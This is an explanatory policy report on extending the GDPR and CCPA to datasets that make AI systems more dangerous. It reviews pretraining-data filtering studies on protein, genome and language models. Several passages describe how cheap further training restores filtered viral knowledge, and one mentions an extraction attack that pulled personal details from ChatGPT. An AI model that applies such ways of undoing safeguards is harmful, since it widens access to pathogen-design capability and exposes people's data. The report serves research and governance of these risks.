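# Extending the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act to data that makes AI systems dangerous

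## The proposal and the two laws it would extend

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning information about identifiable living people. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is its nearest American counterpart. Both laws aim to protect people from misuse of information about them. Some researchers in AI governance, the study of how states and companies should control artificial intelligence, have suggested also using such laws to control data that gives AI systems dangerous abilities. An AI model gets most of its abilities from its training data, so training one on laboratory results about how viruses spread might help its users design a weapon. A dataset is dangerous in this sense if using it to train or run an AI system measurably increases the system's ability to cause serious harm.

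### The proposal

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) make this proposal in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Policymakers had focused on controlling them by limiting the supply of computing power and testing finished models. Hausenloy and colleagues argue for controlling data as well. This can work earlier than testing, because a developer who removes harmful material before training keeps the model from learning it.

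The paper outlines fifteen mechanisms and discusses five at length: hidden markers that reveal when someone has trained a model on a text, compulsory filtering, reporting duties, security rules, and identity checks on buyers of data. The extension of privacy law is among the other ten and gets two sentences in a paragraph on restricting access to dangerous datasets. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the GDPR and the CCPA as laws that aim to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access, and call for extending both to "data that could lead to the development of unsafe AI systems". The rest of the paragraph lists the controls they have in mind, including licences, background checks, paywalls and limits on publishing the most dangerous collections.

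A later entry in the same list returns to privacy law, mostly to close gaps in privacy protection. It notes that the GDPR's definition of personal data does not explicitly mention synthetic (machine-generated) data, even when someone could link that data back to an individual. It also argues that the CCPA's consent rules should address AI systems that infer sensitive facts from harmless ones. Both gaps are narrower than the entry suggests, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, however it arose, and the CCPA already counts inferences about a consumer as personal information. Only one phrase in the entry, on regulating "non-sensitive data itself", goes beyond people's privacy.

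The proposal is only two sentences and a phrase long, and it leaves much open. The paper deliberately does not define the data that an extended law would cover. Hausenloy and colleagues observe that people disagree about what counts as unsafe content, and that a model may need to see racist text to recognise racism. They would rather make developers report their choices for the public to examine than prescribe a definition. The paper also does not identify the legal power under which the EU or California could extend a privacy law to data about no one, or the regulator that would apply the extended law. Its closing pages present its own framework as an improvement on the GDPR, which it describes as broadly restrictive and focused on individual rights, and leave the adaptation of existing data laws to future research.

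Three months earlier, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) had argued more boldly in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that governments can govern AI without new regulatory frameworks. They argue that lawmakers define risky models by their size or the computation used to train them, yet a small model with the right data can match a much larger one on a particular task. A model that has never received a person's social security number is also very unlikely to produce it. They conclude that rules should focus on data, which existing law already covers extensively.

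The paper's examples do not support so broad a conclusion. They are personal identifiers, child sexual abuse material and classified documents, all of which the law restricts whether or not anyone trains a model on them. Most published virology belongs to none of these groups. By the paper's own account, models can also combine ordinary pieces of information into something new, as when a system with one physics textbook and one chemistry textbook works out how to build a toy rocket. A ban on sensitive data would not cover the harmless information from which a model could work it out. A few paragraphs before the claim, the paper is more cautious and refers to "expanding and modifying" existing laws.

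Specialists in privacy law doubt that the existing rules are enough even to protect privacy. In *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, King and Meinhardt (2024) argue that mass data collection harms society, and that individuals cannot remedy this harm by exercising rights over their own records. A dangerous dataset is an extreme case of this problem, because the people hurt by a resulting weapon may have no connection to the data.

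### How the GDPR works

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since May 2018. It governs the processing of personal data. "Processing" covers almost anything a person can do with data, including collecting, storing, combining, publishing and erasing it, so it also covers training a model on personal data. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. The test for "identifiable" is complicated, and many disputes about AI depend on it.

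Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process data. Controllers can be businesses, universities, charities or public bodies. A company that only stores or handles data on a controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties.

A controller needs a lawful ground before it processes anything. Article 6 offers six:

- the data subject has consented;
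- the processing is necessary for a contract with that person;
- a legal obligation requires it;
- it protects someone's vital interests, such as their life;
- it serves a public task;
- it serves the legitimate interests of the controller or someone else, and the data subject's interests and rights do not override them.

King and Meinhardt call consent the strictest ground, because the person can later withdraw it, and say that legitimate interests gives a business the most latitude. A developer that gathers text from millions of web pages has no practical way to ask everyone named there for consent, so legitimate interests is the natural ground to claim.

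A controller that has a ground for processing data must also follow the seven principles in Article 5, which apply to all processing. It must act lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation), and it must collect no more than those purposes require (data minimisation). It must keep the data accurate and secure, and hold it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Under the seventh principle, accountability, the controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the other six.

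Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of personal data, among them health and genetic data, political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Processing these is unlawful unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, or scientific research that has a basis in law and suitable safeguards. Article 9 is the closest thing in the GDPR to a list of dangerous data, but it lists these categories because of the risks to the person described, such as discrimination or exposure.

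Data subjects can enforce much of this themselves. They can ask a controller what data it holds about them and get a copy, have errors corrected, have data erased in certain circumstances, take their data to another service, and object to processing based on legitimate interests. Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must describe the planned processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. If those measures would still leave a high risk, the controller must consult the regulator before processing begins.

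Each member state has at least one supervisory authority, a regulator that can investigate controllers, order changes, ban processing and impose fines. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million. The limits are half as large for breaches of some of the more technical duties.

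### How the CCPA works

California's legislature passed the CCPA in 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020 by approving Proposition 24, whose changes took effect in January 2023. The law protects California residents, whom it calls consumers, and binds far fewer organisations than the GDPR does. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it covers a for-profit business that operates in the state and controls personal information if the business meets any one of three conditions: it has annual revenue of at least $26.625 million; it buys, sells or shares the personal information of 100,000 or more residents or households; or it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Non-profit organisations and government agencies are generally exempt, so a university laboratory that posts pathogen data online would usually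 have no duties under the law, whatever the data contained.

The CCPA defines personal information as information that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household. Unlike the GDPR, it excludes publicly available information. This exclusion matters to companies that train models on the open web.

Consumers have a right to know what information a business has collected about them, where it came from and who received it. They can require the business to correct inaccurate information and to delete information it collected from them, with exceptions such as completing a transaction or meeting a legal obligation. They can also opt out of the sale of their information and of its sharing for advertising that follows them from one site to another. A business has 45 days to answer a request to know, delete or correct, and can extend that to 90. It has 15 business days to act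 on an opt-out.

Consumers have a further right over sensitive personal information, such as government identity numbers, precise location, genetic data and the contents of messages. They can tell a business to use it only for limited purposes, such as providing the service they requested. This is weaker than the GDPR's protection of special categories of data, because the business may use the information more widely until the consumer tells it to stop.

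Proposition 24 also created the regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy. It has a five-member board, writes regulations under the statute, audits businesses and brings administrative cases. The state's Attorney General can also sue. CalPrivacy's newest rules borrow the risk assessment from European law. According to its *7 Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect*, since 1 January 2026 a business has had to complete one before it sells personal information, processes sensitive information, or uses or trains certain automated technologies.

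The agency adjusts penalties for inflation every two years. The current maximums are $2,663 per violation and $7,988 per violation that is intentional or involves children under 16 (Orrick, 2024). The next adjustment is due in January 2027. Because penalties apply per violation, a business that committed one violation against each of 100,000 people could in theory owe $266.3 million. Actual penalties have been much smaller. CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) records a $2.975 million penalty in November 2026 over opt-out tools that did not work, along with an order to test those tools every quarter.

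### Justification first, or objection later

Suppose a software company wants to train a model on its customers' help-desk conversations. In the EU, it must first choose a lawful ground for using them and be able to defend that choice to a supervisory authority. If no ground applies, the training is unlawful even if no customer complains. In California, the company needs no such ground. It can generally train on the conversations as long as it has told customers what it collects and why, keeps to uses compatible with that notice, and responds when people exercise their rights.

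The difference between the two laws has narrowed slightly. Since 2023, a Californian business may collect, use and keep personal information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate to purposes that consumers would expect, that are compatible with what it disclosed, or that they agreed to. Businesses must also get consent before selling the data of children under 16. But California law still allows the use of personal data by default, and King and Meinhardt's first recommendation for American law is to move from opt-out to opt-in.

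For dangerous data, this difference in starting point matters more than any difference in fines. If processing is allowed until someone objects, the law depends on people with a reason to object, and a table of viral mutations has no data subject to do so. A law that requires a justification first can work without a data subject, because a regulator can ask the controller for the justification directly. The GDPR's own grounds for processing would still need rewriting, since the legitimate interests test weighs the controller's interests against those of a data subject, and this data has none.

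### Access is a small part of either law

The two laws do much more than protect sensitive data against unauthorised access, which is how Hausenloy and colleagues describe them. Both also cover ordinary personal data, and most of their rules bind organisations that hold the data lawfully. Security is one of the GDPR's seven principles, and breaches of the detailed security duty in Article 32 carry the lower tier of fines. Article 1 gives the regulation a second aim besides protecting people, which is the free movement of personal data within the Union. Member states may not restrict that movement for the sake of data protection. A regime for pathogen data would probably have the opposite aim of restricting the data's movement.

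The part of California's law that best matches the description is the consumer's right to sue. According to the FAQs, individuals cannot sue over most violations but can sue after certain data breaches, for a current maximum of $799 per consumer per incident. The right applies when a theft or disclosure resulted from a business's failure to maintain reasonable security, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The rest of the statute concerns what businesses do with information they already have.

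The largest CCPA penalty up to May 2026 arose from conduct of that kind, not from a data breach. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), General Motors collected location and driving data through OnStar, a service that gives directions and summons help after a crash. The state alleged that the company kept the data long after OnStar needed it and, between 2020 and 2024, sold records on hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, who wanted to build a product for insurers. General Motors agreed, subject to court approval, to pay $12.75 million, to delete most of the driving data it had kept unless customers expressly consented to its retention, and to stop selling such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The company had reportedly made about $20 million from the sales nationwide.

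Correcting the mistake in the description both strengthens and weakens the case for the proposal. Privacy law has better tools for controlling dangerous data than restrictions on access, because purpose limitation and data minimisation can restrain a developer that obtained a dataset lawfully and then wants to train something else on it. But it lacks the tools that Hausenloy and colleagues ask for, since neither the GDPR nor the CCPA makes anyone obtain a general licence to hold data or pass a background check to receive it.

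### Three ways to extend a privacy law

"Extend" can mean three things, and the choice among them determines who has to act and how much they can achieve. An example of the data at issue is a laboratory's file that records how each of several thousand mutations changes a virus's ability to infect human cells.

Interpretation means reading the present text broadly, which regulators and courts can do without waiting for a legislature. They have already done it for AI. The GDPR never mentions "artificial intelligence", yet King and Meinhardt recount that Italy's supervisory authority relied on it in March 2023 to demand that OpenAI block Italian users from ChatGPT, partly because of how the company had used people's conversations for training. Gupta and colleagues' claim depends on this sense of extension. To apply the GDPR to the mutation file, though, a regulator would first have to find data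 about an identifiable person in it. If the file still carried details of the patients who gave the samples, the GDPR would apply to those details. The laboratory could escape the law by making the file truly anonymous, and it would then have no duty under the GDPR for the dangerous measurements that remained.

Hausenloy and colleagues call for the laws to "cover" new data, which most naturally means amending their text. Legislators do revisit both laws. For example, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) set out to revise the CCPA's definition of personal information. Legislators could likewise add hazardous biological data to the GDPR's special categories in Article 9, but they would also have to change the regulation's scope and every provision that assumes a data subject, from explicit consent to the right of erasure.

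Adding dangerous datasets to the GDPR would mean new restrictions on training data at a time when EU governments are trying to loosen the old ones. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and streamline AI training. The privacy group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI". The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

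A separate statute could copy the privacy law's methods without changing that law. California took this approach within privacy with its Delete Act, which places extra duties on data brokers, including registration. CalPrivacy's *Laws and regulations* lists the act alongside the CCPA as a law the agency enforces. A statute on dangerous datasets could adopt the impact assessment, the limits on reuse and the turnover-based fine, omit the rights that need a data subject, and add the licences and background checks that privacy law lacks. It would cover the mutation file directly. Its drafters would also have to supply everything the two-sentence proposal leaves out, starting with a definition of dangerous datasets, and find a regulator able to assess virology as well as privacy notices.

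## Showing that a dataset makes AI systems more dangerous

A law that restricts data burdens everyone who uses the data, including researchers who design vaccines. Legislators can justify that burden only if withholding the data reduces AI systems' dangerous capabilities enough to outweigh it. They need evidence of this before drafting the law, because they cannot define dangerous datasets without knowing which ones add to those capabilities.

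The clearest test is to train two otherwise identical models, one on the full dataset and one on the same dataset with the suspect material removed (data filtering), and then test both on the dangerous subject and on unrelated ones. The difference in their results on the dangerous subject measures how much the suspect material contributed. Any difference on the unrelated subjects is part of the downside of removing it. Researchers can also check whether the filtered model regains the lost ability after a little more training (fine-tuning) or when given the missing information along with a question.

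*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Most published experiments use models far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Viral data in biological models

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids and a genome is a chain of DNA or RNA letters, so a model can learn to predict missing parts of a sequence much as a language model predicts missing words. It can then estimate how a mutation will affect a virus, which is useful to vaccine designers and possibly to someone who wants a more dangerous virus. Jassi Pannu, a health security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that the concern is about these specialised models, not off-the-shelf chatbots.

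The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins from the training data for its open version. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model trained on about nine trillion DNA letters, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exclusion noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on tests about viruses, and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

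Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) then trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses. The model became better at predicting sequences from such viruses that were not in the new training data. It also became better at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, although Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call this ability modest. The experiment showed that other people can partly undo a developer's decision to exclude data. It could not show how much ability the exclusion had removed, because no version of Evo 2 had been trained with the viral genomes from the start.

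Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using an older protein model, ESM-2. They trained it from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They trained some versions on every protein in the collection and others on filtered data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed proteins from all viruses and their close relatives.

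In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effects, and their scores measured how well the rankings agreed with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. At the largest size, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score on viral mutations by 0.124. The drop was 0.068 at 650 million parameters, and too small to distinguish from chance in smaller models. Scores on non-viral proteins hardly changed. The effect grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral mutations. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but 99% as much on non-viral ones.

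The loss varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the average loss, and they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had reduced the model's ability to predict mutations. The loss for the influenza family was close to zero, at 0.018. A legislator could not justify restricting influenza sequences on these results alone. But ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than some other protein models, and in the largest models filtering tended to reduce performance most on the families that the unfiltered model had learned best. Filtering might therefore reduce a better model's performance more.

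Further training on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost ability for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Leaving viral data out of an openly released model therefore gives little protection while anyone can download the data and train the model on it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data. This supports Hausenloy and colleagues' focus on restricting access, but only for data that is not already public, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues limit their proposal to newly created data.

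### Hazardous text in language models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most detailed test on language models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and tried to keep biology relevant to weapons out of the training data. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from papers on hazardous biology. The strict version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training collection and 9.36% of a smaller collection used in the final stage. A lighter version used a second program in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of the smaller collection.

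The researchers then asked the models questions that experts had written as a safe substitute for real weapons knowledge, leaving out any that other models could answer from the choices alone. In one format the model saw all four answers together, and in the other it rated each answer separately. Guessing would score about 25% in either format.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Lighter final stage |
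|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, answers shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The strict filter removed about 42% of the model's advantage over guessing when the answers were shown together, and all of it when they were rated separately. General performance fell by about half a point under the strict filter and rose under the lighter one. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

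Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a smaller effect in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing, which was only 8.7 points to begin with. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose, though the mathematics results were noisy. They left open whether later training would restore the lost knowledge.

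Neither study shows what happens as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads. Both filters worked better on larger models. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training computation to match the largest token-filtered model on medical text, and about one-thirtieth to match the largest document-filtered model. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

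Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A model could likewise learn dangerous knowledge from a few sentences in documents that no one would call dangerous, and a law that classifies whole datasets would miss those sentences.

Researchers can also start from a trained model and trace its knowledge back to particular text. *Bergson* (2026), a paper about software for this purpose, describes a test on one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The researchers trained it further, mostly on hazardous biology, and estimated how much each token contributed to its answers. Removing the tokens that the software picked out raised the model's error by 0.062, while removing random tokens raised it by 0.003. A regulator could use such a method to find which part of a large dataset to restrict.

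### What filtering does not stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given the summary of a research paper containing each answer. A law that covered only training would miss this use, so a definition of dangerous data has to include data used to run a system. O'Brien and colleagues add that the AI may contribute little in such cases, because a person who can search for the paper can also read it.

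Further training can overcome the filter too, though it takes more effort than undoing safeguards added to a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for such an attack would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing, and note that the collections and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. If they are right, restricting access to well-organised specialist data would make a filter last longer.

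Filtering also prevents bad behaviour less reliably than it removes knowledge. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and can be easier to manipulate in some ways. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to insult people or obey harmful requests does not depend on any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Restricting dangerous data is therefore much more promising for pathogen biology than for behaviours such as manipulation or deception.

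### From test scores to harm and cost

All these experiments measure scores, and no accepted method converts a lower score on viral proteins into a lower chance of an epidemic, as Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge. Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, also caution that Evo 2's abilities do not show that such models can design dangerous new pathogens.

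In studies of human users, AI has helped much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks related to virology. In a 2026 study of biosecurity tasks done on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. If laboratory skill is the main obstacle to making a weapon, restricting data prevents less harm than the test scores suggest. However, some researchers think this obstacle is overstated, and newer models may give better practical guidance than those in the laboratory study.

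Withholding data would also harm research more than the experiments imply. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that scientists cannot identify in advance which data points to remove to block dangerous predictions without losing useful ones. They would have to exclude large amounts of data, which the report describes as impractical and likely to hinder research. It recommends that federal agencies fund more public biological datasets for AI.

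Maiwald and colleagues' results answer only part of that objection. Their broadest filter removed 4.8% of the protein collection without harming performance on the rest, so excluding a large category need not damage a model generally. But in the National Academies' example, scientists want to keep a model's ability to predict whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. Maiwald and colleagues count every loss of performance on viral proteins as a success, including losses that would hinder vaccine research. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a model built for virology, lists biosafety among the reasons virologists have made limited use of the ESM and Evo models. Much of the harm from excluding data therefore falls on virologists, and a rule that gave approved researchers access to the data would harm them less than one that kept it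 out of every model.

### Data about people

The link between dataset and harm is often easier to show for data about people, because the harm is exposing, recognising or imitating a particular person. Gupta and colleagues cite an attack on ChatGPT that extracted identifying details of dozens of people from its training data. It is clear without a scaling experiment that withholding those details would have prevented the leak.

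Face recognition uses photographs in two ways. A developer trains the system on many faces so that it learns to judge whether two pictures show the same person. The operator then compares a new picture with a reference collection of known people, such as the one Clearview AI assembled from public websites. Even a perfectly accurate system cannot name someone who is not in the reference collection. Keeping a person's photographs out of that collection therefore protects the person much more than keeping them out of the training set, because a system trained on other faces can still recognise that person.

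Abuse imagery is a harder case. LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned images, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in the dataset, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a cleaned version.

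The suspected entries made up less than one in a million of the total. According to Gupta and colleagues, however, models are more likely to memorise unusual or duplicated items than ordinary ones, so a large amount of innocent data does not dilute a few harmful images. Removing the images prevents a model from reproducing them but may not prevent it from producing new abuse images, because a generator can combine what it learned from lawful pictures of children with what it learned from lawful adult pornography. Thiel's count does not measure how much the illegal images add to that ability. The case for removing them holds regardless, because every copy harms the child it shows and possessing it is already a crime in most countries.

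Impersonation needs very little data about the victim. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a speech model trained on about 60,000 hours of recordings that could imitate a new voice from a three-second sample. It could not imitate that person without the sample, so the sample clearly makes the impersonation possible. But anyone who has appeared in a video or left a voicemail has already supplied enough. Restricting access cannot realistically protect voices and faces that people show in public, but limiting the purposes for which others may use them still could.

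Some developers already filter data about people more thoroughly than data about weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal information and sexual content before training, but leaves detection tailored to specific harms for future work.

### Can a model work out what it was not shown?

A critic of data controls can object that withholding dangerous information is pointless if a capable model can reconstruct it. Gupta and colleagues distinguish retrieval from derivation, which helps in judging this objection. In retrieval, a model repeats information from its training data or from material it receives while running. In derivation, it combines separate pieces into information that none of them contains, as in their toy rocket example.

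Controls on source data work well against retrieval, because a model cannot reproduce a unique sequence it was not trained on. Biological models also retrieve training data, as language models do. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* that Evo 2 sometimes reproduces long stretches of its training sequences.

Derivation is the more serious problem, and it has grown. In 2024 Gupta and colleagues wrote that its limits were unclear, and cited evidence that language models' research ideas lacked variety. By September 2026 Chan and colleagues had cited AI agents that outperformed the median human expert on several computer-based tasks in DNA design. They also described genome models that produced 16 working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) with substantially new sequences, so these models were not merely repeating their data.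 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that has passed a filter.

The objection is strong for textbook knowledge. General chemistry, programming and undergraduate biology appear in so many places that removing one source changes little, and the principles that connect the facts are well known. Gupta and colleagues note that a model that can program can turn a description of a software flaw into code that exploits it. To prevent this by controlling data, a regulator would have to keep models from learning to program, which would make them far less useful. AI systems can derive a great deal when the rules are fully known. The National Academies observe that they reached superhuman play in chess and Go by using the rules, without needing additional data.

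The National Academies contrast this with biology, where most of the relevant rules are unknown and models must learn from measurements. The objection is therefore weak for costly laboratory results. In the example of the laboratory's file of viral mutations, a model could suggest which mutations look promising, but no one can reliably predict their effects from the genome alone, because cells and organisms are too complex and variable. This is why Bloomfield and colleagues rank such measurements high on their proposed scale of pathogen data. Maiwald and colleagues' experiments partly support that ranking. When they removed data on only some viral families, the model got worse mostly on those families, so it was not making up for the missing data with what it had learned about other viruses.

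There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will reproduce, and say their scale would need revision if such models generalised well enough. Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered model laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which a filter for viral data would allow. This closed 63% of the original gap in predicting viral mutations, compared with 82% when viral measurements were included. On a separate set of viral tests, the figures were 33% and 51%.

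Those figures come close to a direct test of the mutation file's value. They suggest that harmless data can provide a good part of the ability but does not fully replace viral measurements. Controlling access to the measurements also helps less if automated laboratories make the experiments cheap to repeat, because a dangerous user will then have less need for the original file.

### How the types of dataset compare

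The table shows how strong the evidence is that withholding each type of data reduces the related dangerous ability in AI systems, not how severe the harms are. The evidence is clearest for data about people, but most of the pathogen data that prompted the proposal is not about people.

| Type of dataset | Harm it could enable | Strength of evidence | About people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral protein and genome sequences | Design of more dangerous viruses | Moderate: Maiwald and colleagues found clear losses, but mainly for retroviruses, and cheap training reversed them | Usually not |
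| Laboratory measurements of viral traits | Choice of mutations that make a virus more infectious | Limited: good theoretical reasons, few direct tests | Not unless patient details remain |
| Specialist text on hazardous biology | Advice on making weapons | Moderate: large losses on tests in O'Brien and colleagues, smaller ones in Chen and colleagues, no measure of real harm | Only incidentally |
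| General textbooks and ordinary software code | Dangerous knowledge derived from harmless parts | Weak: the information has many sources, and withholding it would remove useful abilities | Only incidentally |
| Identity numbers and private records | Identity theft and exposure | Strong: a model cannot reliably derive arbitrary personal details | Yes |
| Face photographs linked to names | Identification of strangers | Strong for reference collections, weak for one person's training images | Yes |
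| Child sexual abuse imagery | Reproduction of abuse images and creation of new ones | Strong for reproduction, uncertain for new images | Yes |
| Recordings of a person's voice | Impersonation and fraud | Strong for the victim's own recordings, but a few seconds are enough | Yes |

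## Checking whether the dataset is already covered

A regulator may already have power over a dataset that makes AI systems more dangerous, in which case no legislature needs to act. Evidence of the danger therefore doesn't show that the law has a gap. Under the GDPR and the CCPA, a regulator's power over the data depends on whether it is about people, and neither law's definition of the data it covers mentions danger.

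### The GDPR's tests

The GDPR applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", where "natural person" means a human rather than a company. Lawyers check, in order, whether there is information, whether it relates to a person, and whether someone could identify that person. If the data fails any of these tests, it is non-personal, and the GDPR places no duties on whoever holds it.

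The word "information" covers almost anything. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) recount in *Algorithms that remember* that the EU Court of Justice held in *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam answers, that the word includes opinions as well as facts and that the information need not be sensitive or private. A temperature reading or a line of software would count as information.

Information can relate to a person by its content, its purpose or its effect, and any one of these is enough. A medical record relates to the patient by its content. A log of when an office door opened relates to the staff by its purpose if their employer uses it to check when they arrive, even though the log contains no facts about anyone. A property valuation relates to the owner by its effect if it determines the owner's tax bill.

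Whether a person is identifiable is usually the hardest question, because the answer depends on who is trying to identify them and how. A person can be identifiable without being named. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, gives the example of a library card that shows only a number, which is personal data for anyone with access to the library's database. Recital 26, in the GDPR's preamble, requires regulators to consider every means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about the internet addresses of people who visited websites, the Court held that one organisation need not hold all the identifying details. It also held that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate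 effort.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, gives a practical version of this test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A dataset may count as anonymous if nobody can single out a person in it, link records about the same person, or infer information about that person. If any of these is possible, the authority should thoroughly evaluate the risk of identification. Because the test depends on available technology, an unchanged file can become personal data as identification gets easier. But data that never related to an identifiable person is anonymous from the start.

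### Data that is personal for only some of its holders

Hospitals and laboratories often replace names with codes and keep the key separately. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on whether such data is still personal once it reaches someone without the key.

The case, *EDPS v SRB*, began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation for the SRB. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's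 own institutions, agreed. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands, and a lower court annulled the EDPS's decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) overturned that judgment and sent the case back. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (CJEU, 2025) summarises three findings. First, personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, so the regulator did not need to examine the comments' purpose or effect. Second, pseudonymised data is not personal data in all cases and for everyone, because the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. Third, the circumstances determine whose viewpoint counts when deciding whether people are identifiable. The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when the controller collects it, so the SRB should have named Deloitte whether or not Deloitte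 could identify anyone.

The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, derives four conditions under which a recipient can treat coded data as non-personal. The controller's safeguards must prevent anyone from attributing the data to a person. The recipient must be unable to undo those safeguards, must be unable to identify people by other means, and must not pass the data to others who could identify them. Posting a coded dataset on a public website could easily breach the last condition, since anyone might download it. Chiara notes that the Court set no clear standard for the safeguards, so regulators will have to judge them case by case.

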